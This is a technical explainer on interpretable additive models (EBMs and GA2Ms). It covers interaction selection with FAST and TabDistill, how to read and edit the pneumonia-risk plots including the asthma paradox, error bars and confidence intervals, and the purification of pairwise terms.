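Two other methods also ranked all 11 true pairs first. One is a statistical test that fits an additive model with every pairwise term and calculates how significant each term is. The other, Grove, trains one model without restrictions and another that cannot use a given pair of inputs together, then compares their errors. It has to repeat this for every pair, and a single run took almost a week. FAST took about 10 seconds, most of it to fit the curves and less than one second to rank the pairs.

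Two other detectors were clearly less accurate. One trains a black-box model and checks whether the model's average response to two inputs differs from the sum of its responses to each. This can produce false interactions in regions with few rows, where the model's predictions are unreliable. The other, GUIDE, divides the rows into quadrants as FAST does, but it always cuts at the medians and only counts how many residuals are positive or negative, so a residual of 0.1 counts as much as a residual of 10. Lou and colleagues also tried counting which inputs appear together in the branches of ordinary boosted trees, and found that high counts matched the true interactions poorly.

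Further tests used randomly generated functions and varied the number of rows from a hundred to a million. Performance was measured by average precision, which is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one. With 10 inputs and a million rows, FAST usually reached 1. With 100 inputs, it needed at least a million rows to exceed 0.7, and it did badly whenever there were fewer rows than pairs. The functions with 100 inputs were hard cases, with 1,000 interactions each. About eight bins worked best. With fewer, FAST missed some kinds of interaction, and with more, it falsely detected weak interactions in noise.

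A ranking can be imperfect and still lead to good predictions. On real data, Lou and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from FAST with 1,000 pairs picked at random:

| Dataset | Possible pairs | GAM | Random pairs | Pairs from FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole (RMSE) | 1,128 | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.59 |
| Spambase (error rate, %) | 1,596 | 5.09 | 5.04 | 4.78 |
| Physics (error rate, %) | 3,003 | 28.83 | 28.82 | 28.20 |
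| Gisette (error rate, %) | 12,497,500 | 3.95 | 3.53 | 2.91 |

Pole is a weak test of FAST, because a random choice of 1,000 pairs already includes 89 per cent of all possible pairs. On Spambase the differences are well within the spread between repeated runs. On Physics, random pairs do not reduce the error, while FAST's pairs reduce it by more than twice the spread. On Gisette, pairing up the inputs with the strongest curves gave an error rate of 3.08 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from FAST's 2.91. FAST had the lowest error on all four datasets, but its advantage over ways of choosing pairs that need less computation is convincing only on Physics.

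### False pairs from correlated inputs

Correlated inputs can produce false pairs no matter how many rows the data has. If x₁ and x₂ interact and x₆ is strongly correlated with x₁, then x₂ and x₆ will also appear to interact. FAST examines each pair separately, so it cannot detect that the interaction between x₁ and x₂ already accounts for the apparent one between x₂ and x₆.

Lou and colleagues gave x₆, which plays no role in the ten-input function, a correlation of 0.5 or 0.95 with x₁. They then passed FAST's top 20 pairs to the GA2M. FAST could wrongly include the pair of x₂ and x₆, but that pair's weight in the model fell quickly as boosting went on, because the true pair fitted the residuals better. A term's weight here is its standard deviation over the data, the typical amount by which it moves a prediction.

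The remedy works only if the true pair is also selected. Selecting 20 pairs left plenty of room for the 11 true ones. If a user asks for only three, a false pair can displace a true one, and the ranking is not repeated after the surfaces are fitted. The remedy also requires x₁ and x₆ to differ in some rows, as they still do at a correlation of 0.95. If they were exact copies, no method could determine from the data which of them interacts with x₂.

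### How many pairs to include

Lou and colleagues included as many pairs as their computing power allowed, up to 1,000, and found that accuracy was reasonably robust to unnecessary pairs. InterpretML's guidance is to choose the number with readability in mind, by including more pairs than needed at first and then dropping the least important. For accuracy alone, the recommended number of pairs is about 3.5 times the number of inputs for classification and 25 to 50 times for regression. A regression model with 20 inputs has only 190 possible pairs, so following this recommendation would mean including all of them.

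The default number of pairs has risen over the years. According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, it was zero until January 2021, when it became ten. A later version set it to 0.9 times the number of inputs, and another increase followed in June 2025. An "EBM with default settings" can therefore be a GAM without pairs in a 2020 study and a model with dozens of pairs in a 2026 study.

With today's defaults, the ranking often makes no difference on small tables because the model includes every pair. For regression, the default allows five times as many pairs as inputs, which covers every pair in a table with up to 11 inputs. For classification, the default covers every pair with up to seven inputs. The California house price data has eight inputs and therefore 28 pairs, fewer than the 40 the default allows. On the census data, the default includes 42 of the 91 pairs.

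Adding pairs sometimes improves predictions very little. Schwartz and colleagues predicted defaults on loans from Lending Club, an American platform, and varied the number of pairs from zero to nine. Pairs raised the F1 score, which combines the share of defaults that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, by at most 0.4 per cent. They conclude that lenders can sometimes leave interactions out.

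Schwartz and colleagues' other objection to pairs is less convincing. They say one heat map contradicts basic financial reasoning because people with high incomes and small loans appeared more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. But the program fits a pairwise term to what the frozen curves leave unexplained, so the heat map shows a correction to the income and loan-size curves, both of which ran in the expected direction, rather than the total risk.

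### Splines instead of trees

Statisticians traditionally build the terms of a GAM from splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. A penalty on bending keeps each curve from following the noise. The classic fitting method, backfitting, refits each curve in turn to whatever the others leave unexplained, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. Unlike boosting, it replaces the whole curve at every step.

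If a spline curve for one input needs 50 coefficients, a spline surface with the same detail along both inputs of a pair needs 2,500. Trees add cuts only where they improve the fit, which is why Lou and colleagues consider them better suited to interactions.

For curves alone, splines and trees were about equally accurate in the comparison by Chang and colleagues, with an average AUC of 0.865 for splines and 0.866 for EBMs. But splines smooth over real jumps, such as a sudden change in risk at a treatment threshold, whereas trees can produce jumps where the true curve is smooth. Neural versions of the GA2M replace the trees with small networks, and at least one, GAMI-Net, still uses FAST to choose its pairs.

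### Choosing interactions with a foundation model

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes the interactions from a stronger model, TabPFN. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that was trained in advance on many synthetic tables and can predict on a new table without retraining. The paper's method, TabDistill, identifies which inputs TabPFN combines and gives those combinations to an EBM as terms.

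TabDistill treats TabPFN as a black box. For each row, the program SPEX masks different subsets of the inputs and records how the prediction changes. It approximates the results by a short sum of products of +1s and −1s. This is the same kind of expansion that splits a yes/no rule into orders, except that each sign records whether an input is masked. SPEX uses the coefficients to identify which groups of inputs interact in that row. TabDistill then counts how often each group appears across all rows and selects the most frequent ones.

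Jia and colleagues tested this on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 inputs. They allowed every method between one and eight interactions and fitted the same kind of EBM each time. The table gives average ranks among nine methods, where lower is better. Seven of the nine are variants of TabDistill that score the interactions differently.

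| Interactions allowed | Regression, variance explained: TabDistill | Regression, variance explained: FAST | Classification, AUC: TabDistill | Classification, AUC: FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | 3.26 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 4.41 | 3.36 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 3.82 | 4.47 | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 3.76 | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.40 | 4.62 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill's lead is largest when the EBM may use only one interaction. The lead shrinks as more are allowed, and FAST is slightly ahead on AUC at five and six. One would expect this on such small tables, because nine inputs form only 36 pairs and the two methods' lists overlap more as they get longer. In regression, today's default would include all 36, leaving nothing to choose. TabDistill is therefore mainly useful to people who want to show just a few interactions.

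Ranks also don't show how large the differences are, and they can be small. In the case study, which predicts the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s from seven inputs, each method chose ten interactions. The mean absolute error was 536 with TabDistill's choice and 540 with FAST's, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

TabDistill can also select groups of more than two inputs, so the comparison is not limited to pairs. Five of its ten interactions for the Fiats involve three or more inputs, such as latitude, longitude and model type. A model with such terms is no longer a GA2M, and InterpretML does not plot them. Part of TabDistill's advantage may come from these larger groups rather than from a better choice of pairs. Jia and colleagues describe FAST as restricted to pairs, but InterpretML's ranking function also accepts groups of three, as its example on the census data shows. A fairer test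 would limit both methods to pairs or allow both to use groups of three.

TabDistill's choice of interactions was more stable than FAST's. When Jia and colleagues reduced the sample used for selection from 500 to 300, TabDistill kept 88 per cent of its eight interactions and FAST kept 59 per cent. With a sample of 100, the figures were almost equal, at 60 and 58 per cent.

The same study compared trees with splines by giving four of TabDistill's interactions to an EBM and to PyGAM, a spline package. When six models were ranked by mean absolute error on regression datasets, the EBM had an average rank of 2.26 and PyGAM 4.65, slightly worse than linear regression at 4.33. A good list of interactions evidently does not make up for poorly fitted terms, although results from one package on small datasets are weak evidence against splines in general.

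TabDistill takes far more computation than FAST because it has to query a large network repeatedly for each row, which Jia and colleagues note is often computationally demanding on large datasets. It can also pass the foundation model's mistakes on to the EBM, for example when TabPFN relies on a spurious interaction.

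## How are the plots of each term read?

The 2015 pneumonia model is good for practice because some of its plots agree with medical knowledge and others would be dangerous to take at face value. Caruana and colleagues built it to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that a hospital can admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died. The 46 inputs include age, medical history, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The model has a curve for each input and a heat map for each of 10 pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs, for 56 plots in total.

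### The curve for age

The horizontal axis of the first plot runs from age 18 to 106. The vertical axis gives the score that each age adds to the log-odds of dying. The score is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, then rises slowly until 66, then quickly. It crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and then roughly levels off.

Each curve is centred so that its average over the training data is zero, which means a score of zero is the average for these patients. Most of them were between 60 and 90, so even a 65-year-old has a negative score. If the patients had been younger, the whole curve would sit higher, but the difference in score between any two ages would be the same. Going from 50 to 86 adds 0.62, which multiplies the odds of dying by e^0.62, or about 1.9. Centring also makes terms easy to remove, since deleting one leaves the average total score unchanged.

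A histogram under the curve shows how many patients there are at each age, and error bars show how much the score varies between repeated fits. Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients, and each bar extends one standard deviation of the 100 scores above and below the curve. The curve drops above age 100, but this is weak evidence that risk falls, because very few patients are over 95 and the bars there are wide enough to be consistent with a flat line. The bars are much narrower around a small jump at age 67, so that jump may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain it, through changes in activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor early.

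### Adding up one patient's risk

With a base rate of about 10 per cent, the baseline score is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.197. Suppose that a patient is 86 years old (+0.35), has a fever above 41.5 °C (+1.0) and scores zero on every other term:

−2.197 + 0.35 + 1.0 = −0.847

risk = 1 / (1 + e^0.847) = 0.30

| Patient | Total score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on every term | −2.197 | 10% |
| Aged 86 | −1.847 | 14% |
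| Very high fever | −1.197 | 23% |
| Aged 86 with very high fever | −0.847 | 30% |

Age adds about 4 percentage points to the risk of a patient without fever and 7 to the risk of a patient with fever, but it multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases. A score of +0.35, as for age here, always multiplies the odds by 1.42, and a score of +1.0, as for fever, always multiplies them by 2.72. Together, the two scores raise the odds from 1:9 to about 3:7.

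Because the model adds its terms together, a reader can follow a single prediction even when the full model is too big to look through. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It has 4,456 terms, but each contributes one number for a given patient, so the terms can be sorted by how much they raise or lower that patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the top four terms all counted hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. The four counts overlap heavily, so it makes more sense to treat them as a single reason.

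For a second patient with a similar risk, the top six terms were doses of drugs given during or alongside cancer treatment. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7, more than the tripling that Caruana and colleagues state. The doses suggest a cancer that is responding poorly to treatment. The model contains only the association between high doses and readmission, so a doctor has to supply this explanation.

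### Ranking the terms

Software usually lists terms by importance, which can be defined in several ways. InterpretML's *Group Importances* explains the package's default, which is the average size of a term's contribution over the training data, ignoring its sign. An alternative is the range, the highest score on the plot minus the lowest. The two measures can rank terms differently. In the manual's example on diabetes patients, sex shifts most predictions by a moderate amount, with an average contribution of 10.4 and a range of 20.8. A blood measurement called s3 shifts a few predictions by a lot, with an average of 7.3 and a range of 53.1.

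Caruana and colleagues list other measures, such as the fall in AUC after removing the term, and consider none of them the best. For models with fewer than about 50 terms, they prefer to keep the plots in groupings experts already know, such as laboratory tests and X-ray findings.

Importance also depends on how the table divides information into columns. In the census income data, age ranks first among single terms, with an average contribution of 0.85. Marital status, relationship, race, gender and native country each score lower, but as a group they reach 1.28. Their separate scores add up to more, 1.57, because the five contributions partly cancel for some people when combined. A reader who looks only at the ranking of single terms would underestimate how much the model relies on a person's social characteristics.

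### A heat map for two inputs

A heat map has one input on each axis, and the colour of each cell shows the score for that combination of values. In the map for age and cancer, the score rises with age for patients without cancer, but for patients with cancer it is highest in the youngest adults and falls with age. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers, because a young adult with cancer may have had it since childhood without being cured.

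Like the heat map in the Lending Club model, this map only corrects the two curves. The reader has to add three numbers, and can't conclude from the map alone that older cancer patients are at lower risk than younger ones. Between ages 50 and 86, the age curve rises by 0.62 for everybody. The map's colour scale spans only about 0.7, from −0.2 to 0.5, so even the steepest possible fall on the map would barely outweigh that rise. The age curve doesn't show the full effect of age either, because age also appears in a heat map with respiration rate.

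### Curves that show how staff recorded the data

In the plot for heart rate, risk is high for very slow rates (10 to 30 beats per minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), and flat from 40 to 120. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patients in the flat stretch, although it looks like a healthy range. For 91 per cent of patients, the recorded heart rate was zero, which evidently meant "normal" or "not measured".

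This matters if another hospital uses the model, because a nurse there might enter a healthy pulse as 80 instead of 0. The program would then look up a score that isn't based on any training patients. Caruana and colleagues were unsure what the model should predict in that range.

Blood urea nitrogen, a test that can point to kidney damage, is coded the same way. Most patients have a value of zero, and zero lowers the predicted risk. Doctors probably don't order the test for patients who look healthy, so this part of the curve reflects their judgement rather than a measured level. Above zero, the curve agrees with medical knowledge, with low risk below 30 and higher risk from 50 to 200.

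### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared machine-learning methods on pneumonia data. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

The pattern was real. Hospitals considered asthmatic patients with pneumonia to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. None of the 46 inputs records treatment, so a model fitted to the data attributes the benefit of treatment to asthma. A hospital that used such a model for admissions could send asthmatic patients home without the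 care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as a sign of low risk without anyone noticing. The researchers therefore used logistic regression instead of the networks. It was less accurate and had also assigned asthma a negative coefficient, but they could see that coefficient and change it.

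Two decades later, the GA2M fitted to these data was slightly more accurate than a random forest. Its plots again showed asthma lowering the risk, and they showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these two effects as well, but they did not test this. They recommend investigating before removing the two terms.

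### Editing a term

One way to repair the asthma term is to delete it, which gives asthmatic patients the average score. In the version of the model described in *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), this raises their score from −0.2 to 0, and the risk of an otherwise average patient from 8.3 to 10 per cent. The other way is to redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, which is closer to the truth for patients who stay at home. But the data contain little evidence of how far to raise it, because most asthmatic patients went to intensive care.

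GAM Changer is a program for editing curves with a mouse. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician and several researchers used it on the pneumonia data. They deleted the effect of asthma, replaced a sudden rise in risk at age 86 with a gradual one from 81 to 87, and levelled the curve above age 100, where risk had dropped. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded and caused two more of them to be misclassified, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

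That small loss is weak evidence about whether the edited model is safer, because the program measures accuracy against recorded deaths, which depended on the care patients received. If an edit correctly raises the predicted risk for asthmatic patients, the model should fit the old records slightly worse.

The right edit also depends on which mistakes do more harm. A physician on the research team edited a model that predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One edit raised the risk score for very low blood pressures, even though many of those readings were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening false alarms do more harm, so they might edit such a model in the opposite direction.

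Experts can disagree about a single curve. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model of loan repayment in which people with almost no debt had a lower chance of repaying than people with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience with credit. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid penalising people for having no debt. Another participant thought it more objective to retrain the model until it showed the expected trend, and one worried that anybody could draw whatever relationship they wanted.

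Editing a plot also makes its error bars obsolete. Paul Koch, one of InterpretML's developers, wrote in a support thread that the bars no longer fairly represent how the model was built from the original data.

### What an edit leaves behind

Deleting a term removes only the part of an effect that the model assigned to that term. In the earlier example, where the table contains the number of rooms twice, deleting one column's curve would leave about half the effect in place. The pneumonia data have separate inputs for wheezing and chronic lung disease, both of which are presumably more common among people with asthma. The terms for those inputs may contain part of the misleading signal, which would remain after the asthma term was deleted.

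Dropping the asthma column before training would be worse, because the fitting procedure would shift more of the signal onto wheezing and lung disease, and readers would have no plot labelled "asthma" in which to notice the problem. Caruana therefore recommends keeping suspect inputs in the model during training and removing their terms afterwards, and applies the same reasoning to race and gender. This advice is sound, but it removes all of the bias only if the correlated inputs have picked up none of it.

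The InterpretML manual gives similar advice about forcing a curve to only rise or only fall, as a lender might want for income. If the user sets this constraint before fitting, the program can compensate through a correlated input, which hides the violation. The manual recommends adjusting the curve after fitting instead, but warns that this leaves the heat maps unchanged. For example, levelling the age curve above 100 would not alter the maps of age with cancer or respiration rate, which could still lower the score of a 105-year-old. If an input's effect must always go in one direction, the model should not include pairs with that input.

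GAM Changer helps users notice correlations. When a user selects part of a curve, the program compares the affected patients with all patients on every other input and lists the largest differences first. For patients over 100, gender came second among the yes/no and category inputs, because most people who reach that age are women. The list shows who will be affected by an edit, but the user still has to decide whether other terms need editing.

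### Association and cause

A shape function shows exactly how the model uses an input, but not what would happen to a patient if that input changed. Even a detail that looks meaningful, such as the jump in risk at age 67, could come from overfitting, from an interaction, or from correlation with something else, measured or not. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing other inputs and refitting would change the curves.

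Wang and colleagues report that boosted trees and a random forest fitted to the pneumonia data also predict lower risk above age 100, so the drop is not peculiar to additive models. This agreement does not show that the drop is real, because all three models learned from the same few very old patients and could reflect the same accident of sampling. But the drop may be real if people who live that long are unusually robust.

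Whether a curve is "wrong" can depend on what the model is used for. Caruana considers the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers but not for hospital admissions. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, and asthmatic patients did fare better under it. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how patients would fare at home. The data can't show this for people whom doctors almost always admit, and randomising their care to find out would usually be unethical.

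### Error bars and confidence intervals

A bar of one standard deviation on these plots would contain the true value only about 68 per cent of the time, even if its size were exactly right. It is therefore not a 95 per cent confidence interval, which would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. Caruana and colleagues call their bars pseudo-confidence intervals.

The bars in current software are probably too short even for that. They show the standard deviation across repeated fits that each leave out 15 per cent of the rows. Any two fits share most of their data, so they differ less than fits to fresh data would. For a plain average, the spread between such fits is √(0.15/0.85) = 0.42 times the true standard error, so a bar of one standard deviation would contain the true value about a third of the time. Boosted curves are more complicated, but the shared rows shorten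 their bars in the same way.

Fang and colleagues derive proper confidence intervals for their variant of the EBM, which uses a moving average of trees. After enough rounds, the height of a curve at any point x settles at a weighted sum of the training targets, Σ rᵢyᵢ. If the noise in each target is independent and has variance σ², the variance of that sum is σ²Σrᵢ². The 95 per cent interval is then

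f(x) ± 1.96 × σ × √(Σ rᵢ²)

with σ estimated from the data. Where there are few rows near x, each one gets a large weight and the interval widens. The program needs no repeated fits, and because it works with bins, the time to calculate an interval does not grow with the number of rows. Widening the interval by a factor of √2 gives the range in which a model fitted to a new dataset should fall.

Fang and colleagues compared their method's intervals with those from 250 refits of an ordinary EBM on bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the rows. They used synthetic data with 1,000 rows and a truly additive target. Both sets of intervals were designed to contain the true value of the whole prediction, rather than of single curves, 95 per cent of the time.

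| Inputs | Coverage: refitted EBM | Coverage: new method | Interval width: refitted EBM | Interval width: new method | RMSE: EBM | RMSE: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 95% | 0.39 | 2.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 37% | 95% | 0.55 | 3.07 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 51% | 95% | 0.80 | 3.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The older intervals are far too narrow. The new ones have the right coverage, but they are wider partly because they belong to a less accurate model, whose error is 72 per cent higher at 20 inputs. If errors are roughly normal, an interval that contained the true value 95 per cent of the time for the ordinary EBM with five inputs would be about 2.0 wide. That is five times the width that refitting gave, but narrower than the new method's 2.61.

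The theory also assumes that the true relationship is additive and that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which may not hold in real data. It requires the trees' cuts to be independent of the values in their leaves. Ordinary boosting violates this condition, although Fang and colleagues found that the method tends to work well anyway. They leave to future work both yes/no outcomes and pairs that share an input with another term, so the method does not yet cover a model like the one for pneumonia deaths.

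Neither kind of interval accounts for bias in how the data arose. With ten times as many patients from the same hospitals, the interval around the asthma score would narrow towards the same misleading negative value.

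## Does one fitted model have only one set of plots?

For a fitted GA2M, many different sets of plots add up to the same predictions. A heat map of two inputs can represent any effect that a curve for either input can, so an effect can move between a curve and the heat map without changing any prediction. In the simplest case, which Agrawal and Broderick mention, one curve goes up by 5 and the heat map goes down by 5. Centring every term on zero prevents such constant shifts, but slopes and entire curves can still move.

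### One function drawn in contradictory ways

Suppose that a model predicts 1 when two yes/no inputs are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, which is the logical rule AND. Each row of this table is a complete set of plots for the model:

| What the heat map looks like | Constant | Curve for each input (no, yes) | Map: neither is yes | Map: one is yes | Map: both are yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
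| OR, with a minus sign | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Exclusive or, with a minus sign | 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A reader would conclude from the AND map that neither input matters on its own and that the two together raise the prediction, but from the OR map and its curves that each input raises the prediction and the interaction lowers it. Lengerich and colleagues use contradictions like this to argue that people should fix a rule for dividing effects between the terms before interpreting them.

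Their rule, the functional ANOVA, leaves in the heat map only what the curves cannot express. For AND, that is the exclusive-or map in the last row, and for OR it is the same map with its signs reversed.

Formulas have the same ambiguity. For example,

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1

We can write the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ as a straight-line effect for each input plus an interaction, or as a single interaction with no main effects. Centring the terms does not make the plots unique. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the function also equals x₂ + x₁(1 + x₂), where both terms average zero but x₁ has no curve of its own.

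Even the direction of an effect can change. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ as two individual effects that slope downward plus an interaction that rises. But the smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the function is also

0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − ½|x₁ − x₂|

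Now both individual effects slope upward, and the interaction lowers the prediction whenever the inputs differ.

### Purification step by step

A pairwise term is pure if every row and every column of its table averages zero, with each cell weighted by its share of the data:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼTᵢⱼ = 0 for every row i, and Σᵢ wᵢⱼTᵢⱼ = 0 for every column j

Here Tᵢⱼ is the score in a cell and wᵢⱼ is the cell's weight. To purify a table, the program calculates the weighted mean of each row, subtracts it from that row and adds it to the curve for the row's input. Then it does the same for the columns. Changing the columns can disturb the row means, so the program repeats both steps until every mean is zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant. Every step adds exactly what it subtracts, so no prediction changes. If the model has three-way terms, the program purifies those first and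 adds their means to the pairwise tables.

For AND with four equally likely cells, the initial map has a 1 where both inputs are "yes" and zeros elsewhere. The row in which the first input is "yes" averages 0.5. Subtracting that average leaves −0.5 and 0.5 in the row, so the columns average −0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting these gives the exclusive-or map, and one sweep is enough. The two curves and the map each have a variance of 1/16, so the interaction accounts for 1/3 of the total variance.

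### Correlated inputs change the plots

Now suppose that the inputs usually agree. The two matching cells each hold 0.4 of the data and the two mismatched cells 0.1 each. The model is still AND, but the purified map is different:

| | Second input no | Second input yes |
|---|---|---|
| First input no | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| First input yes | −0.4 | 0.1 |

In the top row, for example, the weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0. The curves are still −0.25 and 0.25, and the constant is now 0.4. The total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the variance of the map is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04. The interaction's share has fallen from 1/3 to 1/6 because either input alone now better predicts whether both are "yes". If two hospitals use the same model for different mixes of patients, their purified plots will differ too.

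With correlated inputs, one sweep is no longer enough. If the program starts with the rows, the effect of each input (its "yes" score minus its "no" score) develops like this:

| Sweeps | Effect of first input | Effect of second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

InterpretML includes a purification function, and users can set a tolerance to make it stop sooner. Stopping early would make the first input look more important just because the program handled it first. The function processes rows and columns in random order by default to avoid this bias, according to its manual page, interpret.ml's *purify*.

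Lengerich and colleagues prove that one sweep suffices when all cells have equal weight. They also give a proof that in other cases each sweep at least halves the remaining row and column means, but the means shrink more slowly than this when the inputs are strongly correlated. In the example, the correlation is 0.6 and each sweep multiplies the remainder by 0.6², or 0.36. With 0.49 of the data in each matching cell and 0.01 in each of the others, the correlation is 0.96 and the factor is 0.92. Removing 99 per cent of the remainder then takes 57 sweeps, whereas halving would take seven. The program still reaches the pure table, and each sweep takes little computation. In tests on random tables with random weights, the first sweep moved almost everything, but random weights produce little correlation.

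Correlation can turn what looks like a pure interaction into something close to a sum of curves. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, derives the decomposition of a product of two normally distributed inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ:

x₁x₂ = ρ + c(x₁² − 1) + c(x₂² − 1) + interaction, where c = ρ / (1 + ρ²)

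The curves are flat when the correlation ρ is 0. When it is 0.5, they are U-shaped and account for 64 per cent of the variance, and when it is 0.9, they account for 99 per cent.

These curves do not show what happens when one input changes and the other stays fixed. If x₁ is zero, changing x₂ has no effect on the product, yet the curve for x₂ is U-shaped. This is because cases with an extreme x₂ usually also have an extreme x₁ of the same sign, which makes the product large. For cases that don't fit this pattern, the heat map cancels the curve's contribution to the prediction.

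### Fitted models before and after purification

Lengerich and colleagues purified two kinds of model. One was a set of boosted trees at most two splits deep, which is formally a GAM with pairwise terms, although its training does not favour main effects over interactions. The other was a GA2M fitted in two stages, first the curves and then the pairwise terms.

For the California house prices, the boosted trees' unpurified map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues trace this to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. The latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco meet in the ocean, so a map that still contains a separate effect for each coordinate adds the two effects together there. Purification removed the error.

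Bénard found a similar problem with TreeSHAP, a popular method for dividing a tree model's predictions among its inputs, on the same data. TreeSHAP attributed 16 per cent of the variance of the predictions to the interaction of latitude and longitude, compared with 4 per cent in a purified version. The purified curve for longitude had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area that was largely absent from TreeSHAP's curve.

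Another test used models that imitate COMPAS, a commercial score used in US bail decisions to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Before purification, many main effects in the boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in the other models. Purification brought them much closer together. An auditor who looked only at unpurified curves could therefore report the wrong direction for an input's effect.

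The GA2M needed less correction because its curves had already captured most of the main effects. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification did not visibly change the age curve, but it clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appears in many of the model's pairs. Even when the curves are fitted first, the later heat maps can still contain parts that depend on one input alone. When many heat maps share an input, these parts can add up, or they can cancel in the predictions while distorting each map.

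Some purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since purification leaves predictions unchanged, the jaggedness must already have been in the heat maps. Lengerich and colleagues think this shows that tree-based models estimate interactions noisily, and suggest that smoothing the interactions could improve accuracy.

Unpurified formulas can mislead researchers even before they fit a model. An earlier simulation study concluded that random forests are poor at learning interactions between genetic variants. Lengerich and colleagues purified its test functions, using equal weights:

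| Test function | Formula | Purified effect of each variant | Purified interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Interaction only" | x₁x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Modifier" | x₂ + x₁x₂ | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25 |
| "Redundant" | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 |
| "Synergistic" | x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.25 |

The "interaction only" case is AND, which has substantial main effects, and the "redundant" case is OR. All four interactions are equally strong, and only the main effects differ in size. The study's results therefore suggest the more favourable conclusion that forests find interactions more readily when the inputs involved also have strong main effects.

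### Choosing the weights

The right weight for each combination of inputs is its true share of the population, which analysts seldom know. Lengerich and colleagues compare three substitutes. Uniform weights are equal for all combinations, empirical weights use each combination's share of the training rows, and Laplace weights add the two together so that no combination has a weight of zero.

The choice of weights can matter even for a GA2M. In the intensive-care model, different weights gave different purified curves for blood urea nitrogen at values near 50. Uniform weights are hard to justify when inputs are correlated. On the housing map, an empty patch of ocean would count as much as a crowded part of Los Angeles. For the AND model with correlated inputs, uniform weights would give the interaction a share of 1/3, but its share in the actual data is 1/6.

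Ferrere and colleagues defend empirical weights on the grounds that the model was fitted only to the training data, without access to the true distribution. This is a good argument if the plots are meant to describe the model's behaviour on those data. If a hospital wants to know how the model will behave on its own patients, weights based on those patients are more relevant.

Bénard objects that purification requires the distribution of the inputs, which is very hard to estimate when there are many of them. His alternative, TreeHFD, works on one tree at a time and estimates the pure terms directly from a sample by least squares. The objection is weaker for a GA2M, because purifying a heat map requires only the joint distribution of its two inputs, which a program can estimate by counting the rows in each cell.

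Empty cells cause a deeper problem. Suppose that the two inputs of the AND model always agree. The program then assigns the whole effect to the first input if it starts with the rows, or to the second if it starts with the columns. More sweeps won't help, because every row and column mean is already zero.

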